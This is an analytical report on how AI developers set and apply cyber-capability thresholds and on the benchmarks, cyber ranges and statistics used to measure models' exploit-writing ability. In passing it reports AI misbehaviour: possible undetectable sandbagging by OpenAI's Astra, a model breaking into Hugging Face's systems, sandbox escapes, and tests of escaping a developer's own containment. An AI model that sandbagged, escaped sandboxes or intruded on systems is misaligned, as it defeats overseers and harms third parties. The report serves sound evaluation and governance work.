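Anthropic's policy has long been less demanding about cyberattacks than about chemical and biological weapons. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the 2024 version, notes that strong cyber abilities would only "require significant investigation". By contrast, under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, the company could deploy a model that had passed a weapons threshold only after putting the required safeguards in place and reassessing the model. Anthropic's cyber wording in the Forum's list resembles the other companies' thresholds, but a model that met it did not trigger equivalent safeguards.

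Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4 as of 2 December 2026, lists four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could commit sabotage in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automating research, with tests for now focused on AI research. The revision log for versions 3.1 to 3.3 mentions no cyber threshold, and cyber is not among the headings for policy changes in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026).

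Anthropic's policy makes few specific commitments on cyber. The company must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and explain how it chooses which catastrophic risks to assess. It must cover the four areas the policy lists and may add others. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and a cyberattack could do enormous damage without reaching that level. Version 3.1 of the policy clarified that the company remains free to pause development whenever it thinks that appropriate.

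Anthropic has used that freedom. It withheld Mythos Preview for reasons outside the policy; the model's system card covers the policy's four areas and concludes that catastrophic risks remain low. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) described safeguards that block most cyber work on its generally available models, with three tiers of wider access for approved security professionals. In November, Anthropic announced a six-week release pause. Amodei said he could extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

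These restrictions are substantial, and in some respects go further than many written thresholds would require. But an outsider cannot tell from the policy which cyber ability would lead to the next restriction, or show that the company had broken a promise if it released a similar model without these restrictions.

### What version 3 changed

Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, also changed what Anthropic promises about the risks that remain on its list. In earlier versions, Anthropic committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

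Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem, in which each developer's best choice depends on what the others do. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on leading models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

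The industry-wide recommendations also replace the old AI Safety Levels. Instead, at each threshold, a developer should make a strong case that its model will not lead to the harm in question. This suits a field in which nobody knows in advance which tests will be decisive, but Anthropic concedes that companies may have very different ideas of what makes a good case.

The policy keeps some firm duties. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the Risk Report if a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that rival models would pose much the same danger anyway. Anthropic also promises that if it has, or will imminently have, a model able to automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.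 That promise lapses if the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. A new Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for safety work, which Anthropic describes as targets to grade itself against, not hard commitments.

GovAI considered the rewrite's roadmap and Risk Reports valuable for transparency, but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting. It preferred honesty about constraints to commitments a company would not keep, though it worried that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

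### The dispute over fixed thresholds

A fixed threshold is one that a developer writes in advance and does not adjust to suit a finished model. The argument for having them can be set out in five premises:

1. When a model is ready to sell, money and competition distort the decision about whether to release it.
2. A rule written earlier avoids some of that distortion and gives staff a deadline for building safeguards.
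3. Developers can describe a dangerous ability in advance, clearly enough for testers to recognise it.
4. The description will still identify the danger when a model that fits it arrives.
5. The developer will obey the rule, or at least pay a price for breaking it.

If all five hold, fixed thresholds should lead to safer releases than deciding each case when it comes up.

Thresholds were originally meant to serve partly as deadlines. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who worked with METR in 2023 to develop such policies, gives "forcing functions" as their first goal. If a company has declared that a certain ability is unsafe without certain protections, it has a strong reason to build those protections before the ability appears. OpenAI's experience with Astra gives this some support. Version 2 of its framework dated from April 2025. In August 2026, the company announced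 new security controls and said it could not rule out the Critical level, a conclusion it had reached the day before. Anthropic, however, withheld Mythos Preview without a cyber threshold. One case on each side cannot show which method works better, but outsiders could compare OpenAI's decision with a text written beforehand.

Precise commitments can also be hard to meet. Anthropic's first policy mentioned a safety margin covering a sixfold increase in scale, but the company later reported that its techniques could not support confident predictions of that kind. It also disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, having used the extra time to get better performance out of the model. It concluded that its policy needed more flexibility. The episode can also support keeping rules precise, because Anthropic would have had no lapse to report under a vague one. Precise rules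 also suit cyber better than most subjects, since testers can build the target that a threshold describes.

Changing defences are a problem for the fourth premise. A network that counts as hardened today may look ordinary in three years, and the Forum points out that an advanced ability can become routine defensive practice. A fixed threshold could restrict models that no longer give attackers an advantage, or let dangerous models through if attackers improve faster than defenders. Meta ties its threshold to the defences of the day by referring to "current" software and to whether defenders can patch it in time. But a model can then cross the threshold without changing, and the developer has to judge the state of the world's defences while a finished model is waiting to be released. It seems better to define a reference network, date it, and revise it on a published schedule, so that most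 of the argument happens before anyone knows which model it will affect.

Another objection is that the same skills serve defenders, so holding a model back leaves flaws unrepaired. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that defenders now have a "defender's window", in which AI gives them a meaningful but possibly temporary advantage. On that view, delaying a release can itself harm security. The usual reply is that a developer can still release a model that crosses a threshold, blocking risky work for the public and allowing it for approved defenders, as Anthropic does. This answers much of the objection, but smaller organisations may never apply for special access, and Anthropic acknowledges that it is still trying to reduce how often its safeguards wrongly block people who are writing secure code.

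Some critics doubt that cyber misuse needs a strict release condition. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* suggests that the stakes are fairly low when a company runs the model on its own service, because small-scale misuse will probably come to light first and the company can then withdraw the model. That is a reasonable argument for treating such models differently from open-weight ones, which nobody can recall. But it holds only if someone notices the early misuse, and withdrawing a model does not take back exploits that attackers already have.

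The most damaging objection is that developers can rewrite their own thresholds. Eleven days after announcing that Astra might have reached the highest level in its framework, OpenAI confirmed that it was rewriting the framework. Version 3 of Anthropic's framework took effect the day the company opened Mythos Preview to its staff. The timing does not prove a bad motive in either case, and a rewrite can make rules stricter. But a developer that can change a rule when it becomes burdensome is not really bound by it, which undermines the fifth premise.

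Defenders of voluntary thresholds reply that a developer exposes itself to criticism when it rewrites its policy publicly. Anthropic's board must approve changes to the company's policy, and Anthropic publishes each new version with a record of what changed, so critics can see which promises it has dropped. This makes it harder for the company to weaken its commitments unnoticed, but it can still weaken them openly. Anthropic's collective action argument makes doing so easier to justify, because every developer can point to a less careful competitor. The company would prefer that third parties decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough. A fixed threshold would then no longer depend on the restraint of the company that wants to release the model.

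## How cyber ability is tested

Applying a written threshold requires a test that a model can pass or fail. Developers and government institutes use tests ranging from written questions to supervised attacks on current software. The more realistic tests give better evidence of danger, but they are slow and expensive, so there are fewer results.

Nearly all cyber tests measure capability, so testers switch off as many safeguards as they can. Doing so greatly changes the results. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded 120 times with its filters off. When the researchers turned the default filters back on and used ordinary prompts, the filters blocked every attempt.

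### Questions and short exercises

In the simplest test, the model answers hundreds of written questions and software marks the answers. AISI describes this as a common way to assess a model quickly. But it measures only knowledge, and a model that can explain how a kind of flaw arises may be unable to find one in a large program.

AISI began testing cyber abilities in 2023 by probing models in a chat window, and moved on to capture-the-flag tasks as the models improved. In these tasks, the model has to find a hidden string, using the tools it is given and a limited number of tokens (words or parts of words). dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI has 95 tasks in four tiers of difficulty. AISI sorts the tasks by how much experience a person would need to solve them, which is typically more than ten years for the expert tier.

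Models have improved quickly at these tiers. In early 2024, they completed just over 10% of apprentice tasks, and by late 2025 they completed about half. No model completed an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had a 73% success rate on expert tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

Small differences between these scores mean little. On expert tasks, dig.watch gives GPT-5.5 an average of 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%. Mythos Preview's score differs by more than four points between the two reports, which is more than the 2.8-point gap between the models.

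Capture-the-flag tasks also test one skill at a time. The task's designer has planted a weakness, and the model starts with the information that there is one to find. A real attacker has to work out where to look, link dozens of steps across several machines, and avoid being noticed.

### Benchmarks of known flaws

Another kind of test uses real software. Researchers collect flaws that maintainers have already repaired, rebuild the old version of each program, and let the model attack it.

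*CyberGym* (2025) contains 1,507 repaired flaws from 188 software projects. The model gets a description of each flaw and the program's code from before the repair. It succeeds if it writes an input that reproduces the flaw, usually by crashing the program. A crash shows that the flaw is real, but an attacker may gain nothing from the crash.

Building a working exploit is much harder. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, no public benchmark of this skill was difficult enough to measure what the model could do. Two harder benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, appeared in May.

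### ExploitBench: credit for each step

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests models on 41 flaws in V8, the component of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. V8 is well protected, and the researchers left its standard defences on. The model gets the source code, a description of the flaw, the fix and ordinary programming tools, but no example of an attack. It has 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one use of a tool.

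The researchers divided the path from flaw to takeover into 16 steps, grouped in five stages. Software checks each step by giving the model a challenge with random values, so the model cannot pass by claiming success or reusing an old answer. The last two columns show the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached each stage, pooling its three runs.

| Stage | Steps | What the model must show | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
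|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 2 | It can run the flawed part of the program | 41 | 41 |
| Trigger | 3 | It can make the flawed version misbehave in a way the repaired version does not | 37 | 27 |
| Limited control | 4 | It can control some memory inside V8's protective barrier | 35 | 13 |
| Wider control | 5 | It can get past that barrier | 21 | 2 |
| Takeover | 2 | It can redirect the program, then run code of its choice | 18 | 1 |

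Reaching the flawed code is easy because the repair shows the model where it is, but the models differ in how far they get after that. Mythos Preview took 18 flaws to the last stage and ran its own code on all of them. GPT-5.5 redirected the program on one flaw but got no further. None of the other seven models, all publicly available, got past V8's barrier in this version of the test.

Pooling runs measures whether a model can succeed at least once, not how reliably it succeeds. A model with a 30% chance of success in each run would succeed at least once in three runs about 66% of the time. Mythos Preview was fairly consistent, typically succeeding in two out of three runs on the flaws it fully exploited.

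The results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance. When Lee and Brumley added automatic reminders to submit work and keep going, GPT-5.5 reached the limited-control stage on 22 flaws instead of 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8. GPT-5.5 completed one full exploit when it used OpenAI's own coding tool.

Developers who run ExploitBench themselves don't all score it the same way. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the model averaged 10.14 steps per attempt with reminders, captured 70% of the steps across three attempts, and produced 99 complete exploits in 410 attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) pools five attempts and counts all 16 steps for a flaw as captured if any attempt ends with the model running its own code. Both of OpenAI's choices tend to raise the percentage, so the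 two companies' figures are not directly comparable.

### ExploitGym: no credit for partial progress

Wang and colleagues' benchmark covers a wider range of software. Its first version had 898 tasks. The current one has 869, of which 502 are in ordinary programs, 181 in V8 and 186 in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system.

The model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but by default not the fix. In the original study, it had one attempt of up to two hours at each task. It must retrieve a secret that it can reach only by running code with privileges it should not have. An AI judge then reads the record of the attempt and decides whether the model used the intended flaw. The model must pass both checks and gets no credit for partial progress.

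The second check excludes many successful break-ins because the model got in through a different flaw. Mythos Preview retrieved 226 secrets, of which 157 counted, and GPT-5.5 retrieved 210, of which 120 counted. Excluding the other cases makes the comparison fairer, because old software may contain other flaws that a model has already learned about. But a break-in harms the victim whichever flaw the attacker uses, so a developer deciding whether to release a model should look at both numbers.

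The main results also come from targets with some standard defences switched off. When Wang and colleagues reran each model's successful tasks with those defences on, Mythos Preview succeeded again on 45 of 157, GPT-5.5 on 21 of 120, and GPT-5.4 on 3 of 54. The other models succeeded on none.

The time limit, by contrast, hides some ability. Given six hours, Mythos Preview kept solving tasks well past two hours. The older Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 15 tasks within half an hour and then made almost no progress.

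### Why the two benchmarks can disagree

The two benchmarks can put models in a different order even if everyone runs them correctly. Suppose two models each attempt ten flaws, with these invented results:

| Model | Result on ten flaws | Share of the 160 steps | Complete exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 steps on every flaw | 56% | 0 |
| B | 16 steps on three flaws, 2 steps on the other seven | 39% | 3 |

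Model A wins if steps count, and model B wins if only complete exploits count.

Something similar happened with real models. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached ExploitBench's limited-control stage on 16 flaws, while GPT-5.5 reached it on 13. But on ExploitGym, Gemini completed 12 tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 120. Wang and colleagues found that Gemini often stopped early because it had classified a flaw as impossible to exploit.

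Scoring is only part of the explanation. ExploitBench tests a single, heavily defended program, while more than half of ExploitGym's tasks involve ordinary software. This matters because models have different strengths: GPT-5.5 exploited 22 kernel flaws to Mythos Preview's 12, although Mythos Preview did better overall. ExploitBench also limits the number of turns, whereas the original ExploitGym study limited time, which penalises slow models. Lee and Brumley note that the number of turns taken in ExploitGym's two hours varied about eightfold between models.

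Complete exploits are closer to what most release thresholds describe, but partial credit gives earlier warning. Claude Opus 4.8 produced only two complete exploits on ExploitBench, but it was already completing 40% of the steps. Its successor, Opus 5, produced 99 complete exploits.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

ExploitBench and ExploitGym both give the model information about a flaw, so neither measures how well it finds flaws itself. Anthropic tests this internally with a benchmark it calls OSS-Fuzz, after the Google project that supplies the target programs. The model gets a fully updated program and a place to start, with no hint of where a flaw might be. It scores 0.2 for a crash that shows a memory error, and more for each further degree of control, up to 1.0 for taking over the program's execution.

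Opus 5 and the more capable Mythos 5 were almost equal at finding flaws, scoring above zero on 79.4% and 80% of targets respectively. But Mythos 5 earned the top score on 13 targets and Opus 5 on 4. Mythos 5 also did better on a test built from crashes in the Firefox browser, with some of the browser's protections missing, where it wrote working exploits in 221 of 250 attempts, against 131 for Opus 5. Under a threshold based only on finding flaws, the two models would look nearly the same.

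Anthropic has released stronger models since. According to the company's system card, Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests that Anthropic reports. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2, released in November, is even better at finding flaws (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

### Cyber ranges

Exploiting one flaw is usually only part of an attack. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of AI systems for penetration testing, argues that benchmarks of known flaws can't show how well a model plans a whole attack. Some benchmarks partly fill this gap, such as *PACEbench* (2025), which starts with one flaw on one machine, then adds harmless machines, attacks that must pass through one machine to reach another, and finally defences.

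A cyber range simulates a whole network. In AISI's ranges, the model starts with access to the network and has a goal, such as stealing certain data or disrupting equipment. It has to work out for itself how to reach that goal by exploiting weaknesses common in real organisations, including outdated software and reused passwords. Testers record how many steps it completes and whether it reaches the goal.

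AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network. AISI estimates that the 32-step attack would take a person 20 hours. Each model gets up to 100 million tokens per attempt. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, completed 16.

AISI then received a later checkpoint, or snapshot, of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Developers test again close to release because of late changes like this.

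"Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on an industrial control system, in seven steps according to the technology news site The Decoder. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint and GPT-5.5 both got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the industrial equipment, so their failures showed little about how well either model could attack the equipment itself. The later Mythos Preview checkpoint completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. No other model had completed it when Anthropic published AISI's findings on Opus 5 in July.

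The July findings also introduced "Doing Life", a 23-step range with some basic security: antivirus software on every machine, older and weaker protocols switched off, and protection against tampering with network traffic. Opus 5 reached step 22, and Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview both reached step 21, so none of them finished.

AISI has since built more ranges. In December, its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three ranges with stronger security measures. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did about as well on them as Mythos 5. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

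These ranges still don't require the model to choose a victim or gain initial access to the network. In the ranges AISI used up to July, nobody responded to an intrusion, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. CyScenarioBench, a private test from the security company Irregular, includes simulated employees and monitoring that responds to attacks. On nine of its challenges, Mythos 5 had a success rate of 47.0% and Opus 5 had 33.7%.

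### What ten attempts can show

Attempts on a range are expensive, so there are usually only a few. AISI reports that it tested seven models on two ranges in one exercise, with 122 runs in total, or about nine per model on each range. With so few runs, luck has a large effect on the score.

A 95% interval shows how large. It is calculated by a method that captures the true success rate about 95% of the time. One that works reasonably well for small samples is the Wilson interval:

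*(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)*

Here *p* is the share of attempts that succeeded, *n* is the number of attempts, and *z* is 1.96. For 3 successes in 10, this gives 0.356 ± 0.248, or about 11% to 60%. The table applies the formula to results on The Last Ones.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Completions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | April | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
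| GPT-5.5, first report | May | 2 of 10 | 6–51% |
| GPT-5.5, second report | May | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | May | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Kimi K3 | July | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 8 of 10 | 49–94% |

The first scores for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, 3 and 2 out of 10, do not show that either model is better. Two models with the same 25% chance of finishing would get different scores from ten attempts about 79% of the time. Testers would need roughly 290 attempts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 30% and 20%. At 100 million tokens per attempt, that is 29 billion tokens per model.

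Even the rise from 3 to 6 completions between the two Mythos Preview checkpoints is weak evidence of improvement by itself. If both checkpoints had the same chance of success and finished nine times in total, a gap at least that large would appear about 37% of the time. The later checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had not, and this strengthens the case for a real improvement.

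Counting completed steps gives more information about each attempt than recording only whether the model finished. Kimi K3, for example, finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, reports that Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, against 28.5 for the leading US models. These averages are stronger evidence of a difference than a single completion, although some steps are much harder than others.

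Small samples are particularly risky when a developer wants to show that a model *lacks* an ability. By the same formula, a model that fails all ten attempts could still have a success rate as high as 28%, and at that rate an attacker who can keep trying would succeed before long.

### Supervised tests on real software

The most realistic published tests are laboratory attacks on software that people currently rely on. OpenAI's security experts gave its Astra model the source code of a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, ordinary research tools and a goal. The model had to find previously unknown flaws and combine them into a working attack. The experts monitored the work for safety and checked the results, but they could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra succeeded against both targets.

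This is close to what the most demanding thresholds describe, and the model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody had found. But the experts checked the target and found that the first browser build Astra broke into lacked some of the public version's protections, so they had Astra adapt the attack to the official release.

Tests like this are hard to repeat or compare. Once the developer reports the flaws and the maintainers repair them, the next model faces a different target. OpenAI also withheld the names of the products and the details of the attacks because some users may not have installed the repairs. This is sensible, but it means outsiders cannot judge how difficult the task was. Two targets are also a small sample of the "many" critical systems mentioned in OpenAI's threshold.

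A larger set of real targets would help with that last problem. Irregular's FrontierCyber has 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, including browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model OpenAI compares with Astra, solved 34 of them.

### Time horizons

AISI also combines results from its shorter tasks into a single measure, the cyber time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability.

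AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then uses a model's success rates on tasks of different lengths to estimate the length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. This is the time a human expert would need, and the model itself may have taken much more or less.

The horizon has been growing faster than AISI first thought. In November 2025, the institute estimated that it was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026, it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold growth a year. Part of the difference may be due to the period covered, because AISI's earlier published trend went back to 2023, before the rapid progress that came with reasoning models.

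Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. A horizon that doubles every 4.7 months takes about 23 months to grow from 16 minutes to eight hours. But Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, little more than half a year after Sonnet 4.5 came out. AISI says it is unclear whether this is the start of a faster trend.

The general direction is well supported. The estimated doubling time of 4.7 months stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. METR's measurements of time horizons on software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

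The length of the horizon is much less certain. AISI timed people on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. To keep results comparable over time, it also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of what it allows on the ranges. This limit leads to underestimates of what current models can do. The estimate at the long end depends on those six tasks. If they were a random sample of long cyber tasks, a perfect score on them would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 61%, so it would not establish 80% reliability.

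### Saturation

A test is saturated when models score too high for it to distinguish between them. AISI's shorter tasks are nearly saturated. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

Developers have retired several tests for this reason. Anthropic dropped CyberGym from its system cards in July 2026, about a year after the benchmark appeared. In September, OpenAI retired its internal capture-the-flag tasks and CVE-Bench, a set of 40 known flaws. It had used both to assess the High threshold. Scores on older public sets such as Cybench are now mainly of historical interest. ExploitBench lasted less than four months before Astra scored 100%, although OpenAI thinks Astra's knowledge of past flaws may have inflated the result.

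When two models both score close to the maximum on a test, a large difference in ability can look small. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, this happened in many early comparisons of GPT-5.5 and the April version of Mythos Preview. ExploitBench and ExploitGym later showed that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits.

A saturated test still shows that a model has at least a certain level of ability. A developer that has argued its models are safe to release because they fail a particular test can no longer do so once a model gets a near-perfect score. But the test can no longer show how far the model exceeds that level, or whether it is close to the next threshold.

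Testers respond by making harder tests. OpenAI built its own version of ExploitBench from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, and AISI is adding active defences to its ranges. Scores from a new test can't be compared with earlier ones unless older models take the new test too, because a lower score could mean either a weaker model or a harder test. Running both versions for a while would solve this, but it adds to the cost of testing while a developer is waiting to release a model.

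## How test results become a threshold decision

After a model is tested, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation on whether it has reached the threshold. The company's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The possible findings are that the model meets the threshold, that it does not, or that the evidence cannot rule out that it does.

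OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity but did not meet the High threshold for AI self-improvement, which concerns a model's ability to speed up AI research. In biology and chemistry, OpenAI treated Astra as High as a precaution and said that laboratory studies with people might later change this conclusion.

### Ruling in and ruling out

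It is much easier to show that a model has an ability than to show that it lacks one. One supervised success proves that the model can break into a particular system. A failure might mean that the model isn't good enough, or that the testers gave it too little time or the wrong tools. OpenAI therefore calls its results a lower bound on what Astra can do.

To conclude from low scores that a model is below a threshold, a developer has to argue that the tasks were relevant and that testers got the model's best performance. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) notes that developers' policies call for tests that bring out a model's full capabilities. The developer also has to assume that the model wasn't sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. OpenAI concluded from its own experiments that it probably couldn't reliably detect sandbagging by Astra.

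The way testers count refusals can change the finding. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory problems, and the threshold is the experts' score of 80%. Astra scored 63.33%, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. Astra passed two of the four tests for the High level on raw scores and three on adjusted scores. The adjustment is deliberately pessimistic, since the model would surely have got some of the refused questions wrong. It makes sense if the aim is to avoid missing an ability the model has, but an adjusted score can't prove that the model has it.

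Developers often add safeguards when they cannot rule out that a model has crossed a danger threshold, because omitting needed safeguards would cost far more than adding unnecessary ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that safeguards would cost the developer $20 million in delay and lost business, and that releasing a dangerous model without them would do $1 billion of damage. If the safeguards would prevent all of that damage, they are worth adding whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 2%. If they would prevent half of it, they are worth adding above 4%. Few sets of tests could justify 96–98% confidence that a strong new model is harmless. But the developer would pay for the safeguards, while other people would suffer most of the damage, so it helps if the developer has promised in advance to act on uncertain evidence.

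OpenAI was already working this way before Astra. In December 2025, Bloomberg reported that the company was planning as though new models could reach High (Coulton, *OpenAI*, 2025). In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. In July, it did the same with all three GPT-5.6 models, including Terra, a lower-cost model, and Luna, the fastest and cheapest (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). Anthropic had done something similar in May 2025, when it put stronger weapons-related safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model needed them.

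A developer can almost never rule out every dangerous ability. If each new model gets the High label as a precaution, the label no longer distinguishes the more dangerous models from the less dangerous ones. OpenAI partly avoided this with GPT-5.6 by fitting the safeguards to each model's abilities. But an outsider who reads that a company is "treating" a model as High still doesn't know whether the tests found a dangerous ability or just failed to rule one out.

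### Early-warning thresholds

Google DeepMind's framework is designed to leave more time for preparation. The company calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), which include the cyber uplift level in the earlier comparison of developers' wording. Testers also set an alert threshold below each CCL. A model that reaches the alert threshold may still be short of the CCL, but is close enough that a model could reach the CCL before the next round of tests.

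The gap between the alert threshold and the critical capability level (CCL) has to cover both progress between tests and measurement error. Suppose a model would reach the CCL by solving 80% of a set of tasks, models gain at most 15 percentage points between rounds of testing, and a score can be up to 5 points too low. The alert threshold should then be no higher than 60%. A model that scored 62% would trigger preparations even if everyone agreed it was still below the CCL.

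This happened in 2025, when Google DeepMind found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold but had not reached the cyber CCL, and sped up its work on safeguards. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" statement about Astra expressed doubt about the model it had just tested, whereas Google DeepMind's alert was mainly a warning about what might come next.

An alert threshold is only as reliable as the forecast used to set it. In the example, a model scoring 59% triggers no alert, but if the next model gained 30 points, it would pass the CCL. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have already exceeded AISI's published trends. Testing more often would help because less can change between rounds, but each round takes time and money.

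### OpenAI's decision on Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, was at the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had assessed previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. The finding came from a few days of internal tests and expert opinion, and OpenAI described the evaluations as preliminary. It still began strengthening security immediately, because its framework requires safeguards for a Critical model even before release. It also said it would have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

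By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded from further evidence that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. It also judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release in the preceding weeks, though not all of the delays resulted from the Critical finding. After another of its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company had paused certain training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It held back larger runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August.

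OpenAI released the model on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed, though only approved users could use its most advanced cyber abilities.

The finding that the model "meets" the threshold came 25 days after the finding of "cannot rule out", and OpenAI released the model two days later. The definite finding changed fairly little in practice, because OpenAI had already started most of the protective work in response to the uncertain one. If it had waited for certainty, it would have had to delay the release further or release the model with weaker protection.

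The evidence for the finding came from automated tests, an outside company and OpenAI's own security experts. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried, but the score may partly reflect memory of old flaws. In one task, it failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and succeeded with that. OpenAI's newer version of the test avoids this problem by using 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. On that version, Astra took control of the program much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it also found and used two zero-days.

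Sandbox Bench, another internal test, has 22 challenges based on the kinds of software OpenAI uses in its own systems. These programs run code, read files, or control outgoing network traffic. All but one of the flaws are zero-days. Astra succeeded on 10 challenges and Sol on one. However, each program is a single layer of defence, and OpenAI places further barriers behind it in its own systems, so a model that defeats one would still be far from escaping.

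The table shows the results for which OpenAI gives figures for both models. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. Irregular ran the last four tests.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox Bench | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| SRE-Bench, best of four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| FrontierCyber, all challenges | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
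| FrontierCyber, "Elite" challenges | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| CyScenarioBench, solved at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| CyScenarioBench, average success rate | 59% | 27% |

These results show a large improvement over Sol, but not whether Astra has reached a particular level. The expert-led tests on a browser and an operating system are closer to the wording of the Critical threshold. Astra could use the web and up to 64 subagents, additional AI workers that share a task. Astra took 29 hours to break into the first browser build and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. The finished attack could run commands on the computer, outside the browser's protective barrier. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's access to full control within 12 hours.

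### Why the tests disagree about hardened targets

Irregular's results seem to conflict with OpenAI's. Astra's 86 successes on FrontierCyber included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra also failed all seven Elite challenges, the hardest in the set. Yet OpenAI's experts watched it break into a browser and an operating system that the company describes as hardened, and the Critical threshold requires success against hardened systems.

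This may be partly because the two organisations use the word differently. The browser in OpenAI's tests was an official release with its normal protections, while Irregular's "fully hardened" targets may have had more. Astra could also use the web in OpenAI's tests, whereas Irregular's ran without access to the public internet.

Seven failures also exclude much less than they seem to. If Astra's true chance of solving a task of this kind is *p*, and each task is a separate trial, then its chance of failing all seven is:

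*(1 − p)⁷*

Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest success rate that seven failures leave open at 95% confidence:

*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/7) ≈ 0.35*

A model able to solve 35% of such tasks would still fail seven in a row about one time in twenty. Seven failures therefore can't rule out a model that could break into a third of hardened systems, which would make an attacker extremely dangerous. Astra would have to fail 29 tasks in a row to bring the upper limit on its success rate below 10%, and 59 to bring it below 5%.

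The calculation also assumes that the seven tasks are a fair sample of the systems that matter. Irregular labels them as its hardest, so they may be a poor guide to hardened systems in general. If they are harder than most, the true rate for ordinary hardened software could be well above 35%.

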